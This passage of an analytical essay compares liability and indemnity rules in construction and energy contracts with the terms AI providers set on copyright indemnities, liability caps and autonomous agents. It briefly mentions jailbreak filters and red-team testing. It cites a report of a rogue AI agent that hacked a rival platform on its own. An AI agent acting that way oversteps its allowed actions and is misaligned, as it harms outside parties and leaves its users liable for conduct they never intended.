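Tom Stebbins, who led the business-backed Lawsuit Reform Alliance of New York, argued that more liability makes people less careful because contractors lose nearly every case whatever they do and workers never bear any responsibility (Dondiego, 2014, *Scaffold Law Debate Heats Up Over Dueling Reports on Safety and Costs*). The point about contractors is unconvincing, because a contractor that always pays for falls still saves money whenever it prevents one, as the earlier accident model showed. Stebbins' better argument is that insurers treat sites with excellent records much like careless ones. If so, prevention saves the contractor very little. However, Hurd noted that the study had no information on whether premiums reflect a contractor's record.

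Owners may not bear the cost of the law either. Hattery and colleagues describe an insurer whose member school districts faced 270 scaffold-law cases between 1989 and 2010. Most closed without the insurer or the district paying anything, and in many of them the loss passed to contractors and other firms. Making owners liable may do little to make them careful if they can pass the liability to others.

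### Who paid for the research

The Rockefeller Institute of Government, part of the State University of New York, produced the study, and the New York Civil Justice Institute paid $82,800 for it. *Fatally Flawed* (Center for Popular Democracy, 2014) points out that the Civil Justice Institute shared an address and telephone number with the Lawsuit Reform Alliance, which campaigns against the scaffold law. The Rockefeller Institute's director soon disowned the study. In *Its Integrity Questioned, SUNY Institute Retreats From Politically Tinged Study* (Basken, 2014), the director calls the key analytical section "just really awful" and blames poor quality control, but denies any bias. Geddes, who wrote that section, defended it and said critics had to show that the missing factors would substantially change the results. Hattery also stood by the report but accepted that the omissions were a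 valid concern.

*Outside Clout in Final Report?* (Seiler 2014) compared the final report with a draft that the funder had commented on. Stebbins had asked why the estimate of injury awards on public projects was so low, and the final report added an upper figure of $60.5 million a year, about double the original. It also dropped a case study of a bridge whose engineers thought the law had hardly affected its price. Hattery said that a range was more honest for such a rough estimate, and that the bridge offered no useful contrast. These changes concern costs, so they don't explain the injury results.

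Dondiego notes that the Center for Popular Democracy, one of the critics, also had backers: it received money from labour unions and the state's trial lawyers' association. Supporters of the scaffold law often cite New York's low injury rate, but the state's rate of fatal falls in construction was slightly above the national average from 2003 to 2011.

Newer research has focused on costs. HR&Advisors' *Building Trades Employers' Association (BTEA) releases "Scaffold Law" Economic Impact Study* (2026) reports that insurance premiums in New York are 200% to 500% higher than in comparable states. An employers' group commissioned the study, which does not establish whether the extra liability prevents falls.

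### Why construction deaths vary between states

Some states have had more than twice the construction death rate of others over long periods. In *Explaining State-Level Variations in Construction Fatality Rates*, Mendeloff and Gray looked for reasons using data from 32 states over 23 years. They left out deaths from road accidents and violence, which have less to do with how a site is run.

An increase from 6 to 9 inspections per 100 construction firms was associated with a modest reduction in deaths, of about 5%. Inspection rates varied widely in 2013 and 2014, from 2% in Florida to 16% in Minnesota. States that made injured workers wait seven days for workers' compensation also had substantially more deaths than states with a three-day wait, but Mendeloff and Gray think the waiting period is a proxy for some other factor. They do not list indemnity law among the policies they tested.

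The effect of an indemnity ban on construction deaths would probably be hard to detect. A state with 250,000 construction workers and a typical death rate would have about 30 deaths a year. If a ban prevented 5% of them, it would save an average of 1.5 lives a year, while chance alone would often move the annual total by five or six. A researcher would need data from many states over many years to find an effect of that size.

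Non-fatal injuries are far more common than deaths, which makes changes in their rate easier to detect, but firms don't report all of them. Morantz, in *Has Devolution Injured American Workers?*, compared states where federal inspectors enforce safety rules with states that run their own inspections. Federal inspectors cited more violations and collected larger fines. The states they inspected had fewer non-fatal construction injuries but more deaths. Morantz suggests that either employers under federal inspection hide more injuries, or the two styles of enforcement prevent different kinds of accident. A study of indemnities could be hard to interpret for a similar reason, since a general contractor that has to start paying for accidents has a new reason both to prevent them and to keep them out of the records.

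### Other pressures on a building site

OSHA can fine a general contractor, but the Center for Popular Democracy considers the fines small enough for employers to treat as an ordinary business cost, and says OSHA hardly ever seeks criminal penalties. In Mendeloff and Gray's data, the frequency of inspections predicted deaths but the size of penalties did not, which is consistent with the complaint about fines.

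Workers' compensation premiums mostly put pressure on the injured worker's own employer, as in Graham's case, but reputation can influence firms higher up the contracting chain. Some public bodies have "responsible bidder" rules that require firms to meet certain standards to compete for work. Unions also matter. *The Impact of Unions on Construction Worksite Health and Safety*, a report based on OSHA inspections, found significantly fewer violations on union sites than on non-union ones.

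These pressures are correlated with the law. New York has a strict anti-indemnity statute, strong construction unions and the scaffold law, so comparing it with a state that has none of them cannot separate their effects. The pressures and the law may also substitute for one another. If inspectors and unions have already made a general contractor put up guardrails, voiding its indemnity may not improve safety further. The same change could matter more in a state where inspectors rarely visit. An average across all states would hide this difference.

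Following individual firms would avoid some of these problems, but this is difficult in construction. Gray and Mendeloff told Clark University that there have been few studies of enforcement in the industry because firms work at several sites that change during the year, which makes injuries at any one site hard to track.

### How energy companies divide losses

Energy projects offer different evidence because they show what large firms choose when they can negotiate. Gaille and Harris sort the indemnities they see in practice by who controls the site. They describe a contractor building a compressor station, where it had installed thousands of small steel fasteners. When the contractor first started the new turbine, one of these fasteners was in the pipework and damaged the turbine, and nobody had seen how it got there.

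Under a control-based indemnity, the contractor would pay for the turbine, less the owner's share if the contractor could prove that the owner's negligence caused the damage. Under a fault-based indemnity, the owner would have to prove the contractor's fault. The contractor in this case took that position and demanded an eyewitness or a video. Under a knock-for-knock indemnity, the owner would bear the loss because it owned the turbine.

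Gaille and Harris recommend the control-based version when a contractor runs the site and the owner has only a few inspectors there, because the contractor can prevent most accidents and employs most of the witnesses. They find that experienced contractors accept this version more readily, so an owner can use it to screen out firms that don't know the work. The fault-based version fits better when the contractor works among the owner's staff in a running plant, because there is no good reason to presume that the contractor caused an accident.

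Outsiders complicate the control-based version. If a passing driver causes a crash at the site gate, some contracts Gaille and Harris have seen make the contractor cover all of the driver's share, half of it, or none. Others make the contractor cover it unless the contractor was completely blameless. The choice depends on what the contractor could have done. A contractor can hire an off-duty police officer to direct traffic, but can't do much about someone driving at twice the speed limit.

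Knock-for-knock suits crowded sites that no single firm controls, such as an offshore platform. After the Piper Alpha platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, 24 contractors faced claims. The dead included 134 people who worked for contractors and 31 who worked for the operator. Under knock-for-knock, firms don't have to argue over who was at fault for each death, and each firm knows in advance which people and property it must insure.

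Settling in advance who bears which losses may also make work safer, because firms that will pay according to fault have a reason to hide what went wrong. Without that reason, they can share information and prevent the same failure from happening again. Gaille and Harris saw a contractor keep spending money on a collapsed tunnel to escape an indemnity, when everyone would have gained from choosing another route. But a firm that doesn't pay for the harm it does to others may cut corners when it is late or over budget. Gaille and Harris accept that knock-for-knock can create moral hazard and recommend it only where the alternatives are unworkable.

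Their evidence comes from contracts their law firm negotiated and includes no accident figures. It does suggest that sophisticated firms try to assign losses to whoever controls the hazard, even when no statute requires it. But knock-for-knock clauses usually leave claims by outsiders to a separate clause based on fault, and outsiders are the most exposed to many failures of AI systems.

### Deepwater Horizon

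The 1998 drilling contract for the Deepwater Horizon rig, signed by predecessors of BP and the rig owner Transocean, extended the no-fault approach to claims by outsiders. Transocean agreed to pay for pollution that started on or above the water's surface, such as fuel leaking from the rig. BP agreed to pay for other pollution from the drilling, including oil from the well below. Both promises applied regardless of who was negligent.

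In April 2010 the rig exploded, killing eleven people and releasing millions of gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Transocean asked BP to indemnify it. BP accepted that it had to cover Transocean's ordinary negligence but argued that the contract did not cover gross negligence, and that public policy would forbid such an indemnity even if the contract included one.

In *In re* (2012), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana rejected BP's reading. The contract's general definition of an indemnity expressly included gross negligence, and Judge Carl Barbier found that the parties had used clear words when they wanted a narrower indemnity. For example, if Transocean negligently damaged the well hole, BP could make it redrill the hole at 80% of its usual rate.

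The court applied public policy more leniently to an indemnity than to a release, in which the injured party gives up its own right to claim. According to Holland & Knight (2012), BP had to cover outsiders' pollution claims against Transocean even if Transocean had been grossly negligent. BP did not have to cover punitive damages, which courts award to punish especially bad conduct, or civil penalties under the Clean Water Act. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2012) set the same limits in a parallel order on Halliburton, another BP contractor.

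BP (2012) said contractors would be accountable for their actions because the court had refused to give Transocean complete protection. Analysts at the bank UBS, however, thought Transocean's potential liability was "materially diminished", according to Insurance Journal's *BP Fails to Shift $15 Billion of Gulf Oil Spill Costs* (2012). The excluded penalties were still large. BP estimated the likely civil fines at about $3.5 billion, and the maximum could have exceeded $20 billion if BP or its contractors had been grossly negligent.

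The ruling therefore left Transocean with the payments that rise most as conduct gets worse, while BP took over the compensation. According to a Transocean filing, one of its subsidiaries later agreed to plead guilty to negligently discharging oil and to pay a $100 million criminal fine and another $150 million to a wildlife foundation. Transocean also had its own rig and crew to protect. These were real incentives to be careful, but for ordinary carelessness they may be much smaller than the cost of compensating people along a whole coastline.

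One blowout can't show whether the indemnity made Transocean less careful, but it does show that an indemnitor can't always be relied on to prevent accidents. BP had promised to cover the costs of oil spilled from the well, whoever was at fault, so it had a strong financial reason to prevent a spill and supervise its contractors. Yet after the trial, the court found that the spill resulted from BP's own gross negligence and wilful misconduct, according to the findings reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *In re*.

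## What AI providers promise to pay for

Powerful construction firms usually made weaker firms indemnify them. Since 2022, the largest AI companies have also done the reverse, offering to pay if someone sues their business customers over intellectual property, mostly copyright.

In June 2022 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, agreed to cover some claims over code from its Copilot assistant, as long as the customer used a filter that blocks suggestions matching public code. Adobe made a similar offer to commercial users of its image generator, Firefly, in June 2023, and Shutterstock followed in July. These were narrow tools, so the promises meant little to most of the market, as the law firm Proskauer points out. Microsoft then covered its general-purpose Copilots on 7 September 2023, followed by IBM for its watsonx platform on 28 September, Google for a range of services in October, and OpenAI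 for its business customers in November. Anthropic's promise took effect on 1 January 2024, according to Proskauer's *Anthropic Joins the Party Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*.

Customers had reason to want indemnities for infringement claims. Valve, which runs the largest online game store, reportedly rejected a developer's game because it was unclear who owned the AI-generated art in it. WSGR, another law firm, recounts the episode and explains that software companies commonly cover infringement claims because they can foresee them, are probably responsible for them and are best placed to fight them. AI companies were more hesitant because they had trained their models on data scraped from the web, and some of its owners were suing. Users could also ask a model for something infringing, or use it in ways that nobody had planned for. Providers chose the scraped data,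 which is a reason for them to pay for claims over it. Because users choose what to ask for, there is also reason to leave some of the risk with them, and providers have done this by attaching conditions to their indemnities.

### Who pays for what

OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 puts no cap on its indemnity for output, while most of its other liability is capped at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A customer paying $60,000 a year could therefore pass on a $2 million copyright judgment to OpenAI in full. OpenAI also cannot materially weaken this promise without the customer's written consent. In *Microsoft announces new Copilot Copyright Commitment for customers*, Smith and Nowbar promised that Microsoft would pay any adverse judgment or settlement. The amount a provider promises to pay affects its incentives, since a low cap can leave it with almost no reason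 to test its model, as the earlier example showed.

Google offers two indemnities because an author can complain both about the copying of a book to train a model and about output that resembles a passage from it. Suggs and Venables (2023), in *Shared fate*, explained that the indemnity for training data was already part of Google's general promise to customers and the one for output was new. They attached conditions only to the output indemnity, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2023) read both as depending on the customer's compliance with Google's restrictions.

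OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) extend its output indemnity to companies that build on its models and to customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare, but the clause leaves out the ChatGPT Business plan. Databricks (2025), which runs a platform for data and AI, covers models that other firms trained. The main promises compare as follows:

| Provider | Customers | Claims | What it pays | Main conditions |
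|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Commercial customers of its Copilots and of eligible Azure OpenAI models | Intellectual property claims over output, except trademark | Defence, judgments and settlements | Keep filters on, have rights to the input, follow a list of safeguards where controls are configurable |
| Google Cloud | Paying customers of listed services | Intellectual property claims over training data or output, except trademark claims over output | The legal risk of the claim, with no figure in the announcement | Use tools such as source citations, do not set out to infringe |
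| OpenAI | Companies building on its models and Enterprise customers | Intellectual property claims over its services or output, with trademark excluded for output | Damages, costs and legal fees, with no cap for output | Use filters and citations, have rights to the input, do not alter output |
| Anthropic | Commercial customers, for paid use | Patent, trade secret, trademark and copyright claims over training data or output | Defence and indemnity | Use the service within Anthropic's terms |
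| Databricks | Customers using supported models through its Model Serving product | Intellectual property claims | Judgments, settlements and legal fees | A few "industry-standard mitigations" |

### Claims outside intellectual property

None of these five promises covers an injury, discrimination, a false statement about somebody, or a mistake by an AI agent. The bank could ask the model's provider to pay if its chatbot reproduced a newspaper article, but not if the chatbot leaked customers' records. The leak is much more like the construction accidents that worried legislators.

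OpenAI's service terms make users responsible for what its autonomous agents, called "dots", do and share on the users' behalf, including purchases. Users must also supervise the agents in proportion to what could go wrong. ConductAtlas' *Enterprise Output Indemnification By OpenAI* dates this section of the terms to 30 September 2026. Microsoft makes its customers solely responsible for any agent they build with its AI services. Treude found that the terms of AI coding tools treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of what the user intended, regardless of how much the agent decided for itself.

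Custom partly explains why the promises stop at intellectual property. Smith and Nowbar present Microsoft's promise as an extension of the protection against patent claims that it had given customers for about two decades. There is also an economic reason, which is that whether a model copies a photograph depends largely on the training data the provider chose, while whether a wrong answer injures somebody depends much more on where the deployer put the model. But this argument doesn't justify excluding every other kind of harm. A provider is probably also the least-cost avoider when a model invents a criminal record for a real person, and none of these promises would make it pay for that.

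Providers probably also had sales in mind when they decided which claims to cover. Databricks presents its indemnity as a way to give customers the certainty they need to deploy AI. Customers who worry about being sued for copyright infringement can hold up a purchase, but strangers who worry about being defamed can't.

### Exclusions

Several exclusions concern things only the customer controls. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all decline trademark claims over output used in trade, since the customer decides whether to print a picture on a product. They also decline claims when the customer had no right to the material it supplied, including data used to customise a model, such as a rival publisher's archive used without permission. Customising a model doesn't end the cover by itself, so a publisher that trains a model further on its own archive should keep it. Google also excludes output the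 customer uses after the rights holder has complained, according to Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*.

OpenAI excludes from its indemnity any output that somebody has modified or used in combination with another company's products or services. This exclusion is harder to defend, because companies that build on OpenAI's models nearly always combine the output with something of their own, and a literal reading would exclude a large part of ordinary use. The services agreement's indemnity for the services themselves excludes combinations only "to the extent" that the claim arises from them. The output indemnity has no such qualification. An arbitrator might read one in, but a deployer can't rely on that.

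Early versions of products get less cover. OpenAI excludes beta services from all its indemnities, and Google covers only generally available versions of its models. Microsoft excludes Early Access Previews and forbids customers to use them in live systems. Its other generative AI previews fall under its ordinary AI terms and are not expressly excluded. Microsoft warns that preview models may be more likely to produce harmful content or be vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's rules. Providers therefore offer the least cover for their least-tested models. But the exclusions also give customers a reason to wait for the finished version, and a ban on live use protects outsiders if customers obey it.

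The newest exclusion is for Prompt-to-Voice, an OpenAI feature that creates a synthetic voice from a written description. ConductAtlas dates the exclusion to 17 October 2026. Customers must get consent before reproducing a real person's voice and must disclose that the speech is AI-generated, but OpenAI won't indemnify them for the feature or its output.

The consent rule makes sense when a customer sets out to imitate somebody. But a customer might ask only for a calm, low voice and receive one that happens to sound just like a particular actor, whom the customer may never have heard of. OpenAI, which trained the model, could probably check for close matches more cheaply than thousands of customers. In that case the exclusion leaves the loss with the wrong firm, the customer, unless the actor sues OpenAI directly.

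### What a Microsoft customer has to prove

Microsoft's conditions are unusually detailed. Under its Product Terms, the customer must not have disabled or evaded the product's safety systems, must have rights to its input, and must not have used the output in a way that it knew, or should have known, was likely to infringe. If the product has configurable safety controls, the customer must also have installed the safeguards in Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*.

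Microsoft reworded this last condition in August 2026, and its *Summary of Changes* (2026) calls the edit a minor update for clarity. SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026) explains that the condition applies whenever the customer can change the controls, even if the customer keeps the default settings. Customers of a Copilot with fixed controls do not need to install anything extra.

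Suppose a company builds a writing assistant on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, and a newspaper sues the company over an article the assistant reproduced. Before Microsoft takes over the case, the company must show that it met every relevant requirement.

The company must give the model a metaprompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request) telling it to avoid infringing copyright. It must also have tested the assistant for reproduced third-party content, using red teaming (deliberately trying to provoke the failure), systematic measurement or an equivalent method. If the tests reveal significant, continuing reproduction, the company must address it. It must keep a report of the results and its response, and give the report to Microsoft when it makes a claim. It doesn't have to test Microsoft's own services directly. These requirements took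 effect on 1 December 2023.

The filters depend on what the application is for:

| Use | Filter for protected material | Jailbreak filter |
|---|---|---|
| Open text generation, such as journalism or writing assistance | Must block | Must block |
| Open code generation | Must block or label; if it labels, the customer must comply with the licence it cites | Must block |
| Images, speech recognition and other uses | No further requirement | No further requirement |
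| GitHub products | Must block duplicates, or the customer must comply with the licences it cites | No requirement |

An application with several uses must meet the requirements for all of them. A deployer can also choose to run the filters asynchronously, so users may see text before the filters finish checking it. If a filter later flags that text as protected, Microsoft won't cover it. Microsoft still covers flagged code, but only if the customer complies with the cited licence.

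The list of required safeguards can change without any change to the main contract. Customers generally have six months to adopt a new safeguard for an existing service, but safeguards for a new feature can apply from launch. SAMexpert concludes that a customer may need the version of the list that applied when the model produced the disputed output. A company that adopted every safeguard required in 2023 but none added since could have no cover in 2026.

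The terms can also be hard to follow. SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026) for June reported that Microsoft had removed a sentence designating Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, as a covered product. Microsoft hadn't announced the removal, and Copilot Studio was still covered through the separate list of safeguards. Under that list, a customer who connects an outside model to Copilot Studio loses cover for that model's output unless the model runs in Azure OpenAI with the required safeguards.

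Most of these safeguards only prevent copying. The jailbreak filter is an exception, because a user who can bypass a model's restrictions may obtain content much more harmful than a copied newspaper article. A copyright indemnity has therefore given some deployers a financial reason to install a more general safety measure.

### Whether the conditions keep both sides careful

A provider indemnity may make the deployer careless, but its conditions can correct this. In the earlier example, the provider can test its model for $20,000 and the deployer can review the output for $15,000. Suppose the $1,000,000 loss is now a copyright claim against the deployer, and the provider agrees to pay all of it if the deployer reviewed the output and nothing otherwise.

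A deployer that skips the review saves $15,000 but takes on an expected loss of at least $40,000, so it does the review. The provider then has to pay for any copying the deployer misses. It therefore runs tests, which cost $20,000 and cut its expected bill from $80,000 to $20,000.

| Who pays the claim | Who takes care | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Deployer | $95,000 |
| Provider, unconditionally | Provider | $60,000 |
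| Provider, if the deployer reviewed | Both | $55,000 |

The last row shows the lowest possible cost, which no percentage split of the loss could reach. The arrangement requires evidence of what the user did, as does a similar liability rule that De Chiara and colleagues considered. Microsoft gets this evidence by requiring companies that build on Azure OpenAI to keep a test report.

The example works so well because review is the only condition and is easy to verify. Real conditions are longer, and Microsoft's terms include no test of whether a missing safeguard would have made any difference. A company that forgot the metaprompt could lose its cover even if Microsoft's own filter had failed. It might also have to defend Microsoft against such claims, because the same clause suspends any duty to do so under the customer's licensing agreement only if the customer meets the conditions.

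This harshness gives deployers a strong reason to follow the list, but it also makes it easy for the provider to avoid paying claims. In the example, testing saves the provider $60,000 if it has to pay every claim. If it expects to reject more than two-thirds of claims over missed conditions, testing saves it less than $20,000 and is no longer worthwhile. The best conditions are ones that careful customers nearly always meet.

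A checklist may also discourage further precautions, because a deployer that has installed everything on Microsoft's list has little financial reason to add another safeguard, even a cheap one. The condition about output that the customer "should know" is likely to infringe helps, because it works like a negligence rule and catches carelessness that the list doesn't mention. But it also makes the cover less predictable. An editor who publishes an AI-generated image of a famous cartoon character should know that it is likely to infringe, but if the image resembles an obscure photograph, the parties could argue for a long time over what the editor should have known.

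### Covering another firm's model

Databricks announced its indemnity in November 2025. It covers models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, as well as Databricks' own, when customers run them through its Model Serving product. Databricks argued that other companies' indemnities were too narrow because each covered only the provider's own models and services, while most customers use several models in one system. Microsoft was a partial exception, because it already covered models that OpenAI had trained.

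A single indemnity that covers several models spares the deployer from having to find out which one copied protected material. Suppose an agent drafts a report with one model and rewrites it with another, and the result copies a copyrighted article. If the two models were covered by separate indemnities, each provider could blame the other's model.

Databricks can't clean the training data of a model that Anthropic or Google trained. But it can choose which models to offer, add filters and require safeguards from customers, so it has some control over the risk, though less than the firm that trained the model. If another contract lets Databricks recover its payments from that firm, the loss falls on the party that chose the data. Otherwise Databricks acts more like an insurer, spreading claims across many customers and models. The firm that trained the model would then bear any of the cost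 only if Databricks dropped the model or negotiated a lower price for it.

Microsoft treats any third-party model that it offers in Azure Databricks, its version of the Databricks platform, as a non-Microsoft product. It does the same with Anthropic's models in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. Microsoft's *Safety evaluations transparency note* says that the company has evaluated the models that Azure sells directly but not the others. Microsoft thus limits its copyright promise to models that it sells and has evaluated. This protects customers less than Databricks' approach does, but it ties the promise more closely to what Microsoft knows about the models.

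### What providers already owed

Providers had a reason to respect copyright before they promised to indemnify customers, because authors can sue them directly. Anthropic settled one group of claims, over pirated books, for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The claims concerned how Anthropic had obtained the books, not what customers had done with its models, so it would have owed the money even if it had never indemnified anyone.

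The settlement shows that copyright claims can be very expensive for a provider, but not that indemnities make providers more careful. For the choice of training data, indemnities may add little to the threat of a direct suit. They probably add more for output, where a photographer may prefer to sue the company that published a copied picture. If one flaw in a model reproduces the same picture for 500 customers, each customer's stake may be too small to justify doing anything about it, which is the collective-action problem in Tsoy's model. An indemnity in the provider's standard terms helps to solve this problem by making the firm that can fix the flaw responsible for all 500 claims.

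There is little evidence that any of this has changed conduct. Smith and Nowbar wrote that requiring customers to use Microsoft's filters creates incentives for everyone to respect copyright. That is plausible, but they also gave the filters Microsoft had already built as a reason for offering the indemnity. GitHub likewise made a filter a condition of its promise. The filters may therefore have led to the indemnities, rather than the other way around, because a company that has reduced the risk of copying can afford to promise to pay for it. Such a promise could still help customers choose a safer product, even if it didn't make the product safer.

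A stronger test would measure how often products reproduce protected material before and after their providers began to cover claims over it, and compare the change with that in products that remained uncovered. OpenAI's 2023 promise left out free versions of ChatGPT, but comparing them with paid versions would miss the benefit of cleaner training data if both share a model, because both would improve.

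Payments are hard to observe too. Under OpenAI's agreement, the indemnitor controls the defence and any settlement, and disputes between OpenAI and its customers go to arbitration. OpenAI could therefore pay or refuse a claim without the public learning of it. The providers' announcements describe what they will pay for but don't report claims. Microsoft can judge its own conditions better than outsiders can, because companies that build on Azure OpenAI must give it a test report when they make a claim. If Microsoft published how many claims it had received, and how many had failed because a safeguard was missing, customers could judge how much the promise was worth.

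## What AI contracts make customers bear

AI providers have promised to pay for copyright claims, but for most other harms their contracts leave the loss with the customer. Warranty disclaimers and liability caps stop the customer from passing a loss back to the provider, and customer indemnities let the provider pass its own losses to the customer when a third party sues it. If a provider uses all three terms and its customers can pay, it may have little reason beyond its reputation to prevent the harms those terms cover.

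### How common these clauses are

The most widely quoted figures come from TermScout, a company that rates technology contracts. Mack, in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, a guide that Stanford's CodeX centre for legal technology published, compares a sample of AI contracts with contracts for online software in general:

| Clause | AI vendors | Online software |
|---|---|---|
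| Vendor caps its own liability | 88% | 81% |
| Vendor caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Vendor covers third-party intellectual property claims | 33% | Not given |
| Vendor promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Vendor warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |

AI vendors cap their liability only slightly more often than other software companies do. The gaps are wider in the last two rows, which cover promises about the vendor's conduct and the product. These missing promises may matter more than the caps, because a customer can't sue for breach of a promise the vendor never made.

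Mack does not say how many AI contracts TermScout read, how it chose them or when. If there were only 50, chance could easily move the 88% figure by nine points, more than the gap with other software. Chance would probably not explain the 25-point gap in documentation warranties. Mack also used TermScout data in a March 2025 article, *Strategies for Negotiating AI Vendor Contracts*, so the figures may well be older than most contracts for autonomous agents.

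An earlier analysis of TermScout data, Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (2022), broke its sample down into 880 vendor forms, 117 customer forms and 289 negotiated agreements. It treated the negotiated agreements as the best guide to what firms accept. Mack doesn't separate standard forms from negotiated deals. TermScout's *Contract Clause Database* says that the company reviews agreements posted online, and that some terms appear only in order forms. The AI figures may therefore describe vendors' opening offers. The 33% figure for intellectual property also looks low given what the largest providers promise, which suggests that the sample includes many smaller vendors.

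Some writers have added a specific cap to a statistic in Mack's guide. State of AI's *The GC's AI Vendor Contract Red Lines* reports that 88% of AI vendors cap liability at one month's subscription fee, and credits the law firm Jones Walker. In Mack's guide, 88% is the share of vendors with any cap at all. Mack writes that the amounts often fall below industry norms but gives no figure.

A liability cap of one month's fees would be unusually low. TermScout records a cap of 12 months' fees for ContractPodAi, which sells AI software for managing contracts. Barry reports in *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print* that the major enterprise providers also typically use 12 months. A customer paying $60,000 a year could recover at most $5,000 under a one-month cap, compared with $60,000 under a 12-month cap.

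### What customers promise to cover

Treude's May 2026 study of AI coding tools quotes several customer indemnities. Two researchers separately classified 14 documents from nine providers and then compared their results. Replit requires users to cover "any loss or damage incurred by Replit as a result of your use". Cursor's indemnity covers claims over unauthorised use, breaches of the law or of other people's rights, and content the user submitted. JetBrains' indemnity covers claims relating to "Your Inputs and Outputs", including their combination with other data.

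These clauses should affect incentives differently. Cursor's mostly covers things the user did, so it resembles a limited-form indemnity. Replit's has no such restriction in the words Treude quotes, so it seems to cover losses from Replit's own mistakes. JetBrains' also covers the AI's output, so a user could have to pay for a claim over code the AI wrote badly.

Treude also found that these duties rarely appear in the product itself, so a developer may see them only when opening an account. Developers who don't know they have promised to pay won't check the code more carefully because of that promise. The indemnity could then weaken the provider's incentive to prevent harm without strengthening the developer's.

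Anthropic's consumer terms, which Treude also studied, contain a broad indemnity as well. The main terms of OpenAI and Anthropic compare as follows:

| Contract | Claims the customer must cover | Cap on what the customer can recover |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business | Use that breaks the contract, the customer's own applications, customer content | 12 months' fees |
| OpenAI, US government | None | 12 months' fees, but no cap for injury or death from OpenAI's negligence |
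| Anthropic, business | The customer's inputs and data, use that breaks Anthropic's rules | 12 months' fees |
| OpenAI, individual plans | Any claim related to use, but only if the user is a business | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Anthropic, individual plans | Any claim or loss related to use, including products built with the service | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |

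The first row comes from OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025. A newer version took effect in January 2026 and kept the 12-month cap, according to *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page from ConductAtlas, a service that monitors online contracts.

A "customer application" is a product the customer builds on OpenAI's model. OpenAI's clause doesn't mention fault, so on a literal reading the customer must pay even if its application hurt somebody only because the model was defective. That would make the clause a broad-form indemnity, which most US states ban in construction contracts. An arbitrator applying California law might read it more narrowly, because the state's courts require clear wording for such an indemnity.

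The cap of 12 months' fees does not apply to indemnities. A deployer paying $60,000 a year can usually recover no more than $60,000 if the model is faulty, but it could owe OpenAI millions under its own indemnity. Honigman's *AI Insurance Gap* reports that most AI contracts cap indemnities too, so a customer paying $100,000 a year could never recover more than that. OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms do not cap indemnities this way, but neither provider gives an indemnity outside intellectual property, so for other losses the customer is usually limited to the capped amount anyway.

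Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require less of customers than OpenAI's. The indemnity doesn't list the customer's applications, and it excludes claims to the extent that they arise from Anthropic's fraud, wilful misconduct, breach of contract or violation of law. This exception doesn't mention ordinary negligence, which is probably the more common cause of accidents. The indemnity also covers any claim "related to" a user's inputs. Every answer from a chatbot responds to an input, so Anthropic could try to apply the indemnity to most claims about what its model wrote.

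Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), an individual who pays $20 a month can recover at most $120 from Anthropic but owes it an unlimited indemnity for any claim related to using the service. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require an indemnity only from businesses and organisations. This difference may not matter much for safety, because few individuals could pay a large judgment and Anthropic would have to bear most of it.

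The second row of the table shows that OpenAI will accept other terms. OpenAI removed the customer indemnity from the version of the services agreement that the US government's procurement agency approved in April 2026. Bargaining power may not fully explain this, since federal law generally prevents agencies from promising to pay open-ended sums. But the government also got the cap lifted for injury and death caused by negligence, so OpenAI evidently can sell its models without that protection.

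### Responsibility for autonomous agents

OpenAI's September 2026 terms for its "dots" agents make users responsible for what the agents do. Users must also set clear instructions and limits, and review the agents' actions and messages. If they let an agent buy things, they must tell it what to buy, watch their accounts and report errors to the bank or payment provider, and OpenAI does not promise a refund.

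Part of this puts the loss on the right party. Only the user decides whether to give an agent a payment card, and can prevent overspending on the card by withholding it. But Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, point out that the user sets only the goal. The agent chooses how to reach it, and may recruit other agents unknown to the user. They cite a July 2026 report in *The Times* in which OpenAI said that a rogue AI agent had hacked a rival platform by itself. A user who had asked for something ordinary could hardly have foreseen that, and the firm that trained the agent was probably better placed to prevent it.

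OpenAI's wording leaves some room for argument, because it covers what agents do "on your behalf", and an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer isn't obviously acting for its user. Other companies have left less room. PromptArmor's *How Vendors Deflect Liability for AI Risk* quotes terms in which Docker, a software company, disclaims liability for anything an AI agent does or fails to do. Chase, the bank, has terms for agents that visit its website, which hold whoever deployed the agent responsible for its errors, even if it "exceeds the authority you gave it". A user could therefore owe Chase for the damage and recover at most a few months' fees from the agent's provider.

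In its terms, Anthropic makes individual users responsible for all "Actions", its word for what Claude does on a user's computer or other systems. It also warns that these actions may contain errors or turn out differently from what the user intended.

These terms may call for an unrealistic amount of checking. If an agent takes 400 actions a day and a person needs a minute to review each one, reviewing them all takes almost seven hours. Users will probably check only the riskiest actions. That may well be efficient, but they still bear the losses from the actions they don't check. Treude suggests keeping records of who started an action, who approved the plan and who carried it out. With such records, a contract could make each party pay for its own mistakes, much as a limited-form indemnity does.

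### One wrong answer and three contracts

Suppose a start-up builds a chatbot on one of OpenAI's models and sells it to a hospital. A patient asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. The chatbot wrongly answers that they are, and the patient suffers a $2,000,000 injury. The hospital pays the start-up $200,000 a year, and the start-up pays OpenAI $60,000.

The patient's contract is with the hospital. If the hospital copied OpenAI's consumer terms, the patient has agreed not to treat the chatbot's output as a substitute for professional advice, and the hospital owes at most $100, because the patient paid nothing. But the cap applies only as far as the law permits. Suppose a court refuses to apply it to a serious injury and the hospital owes the full $2,000,000.

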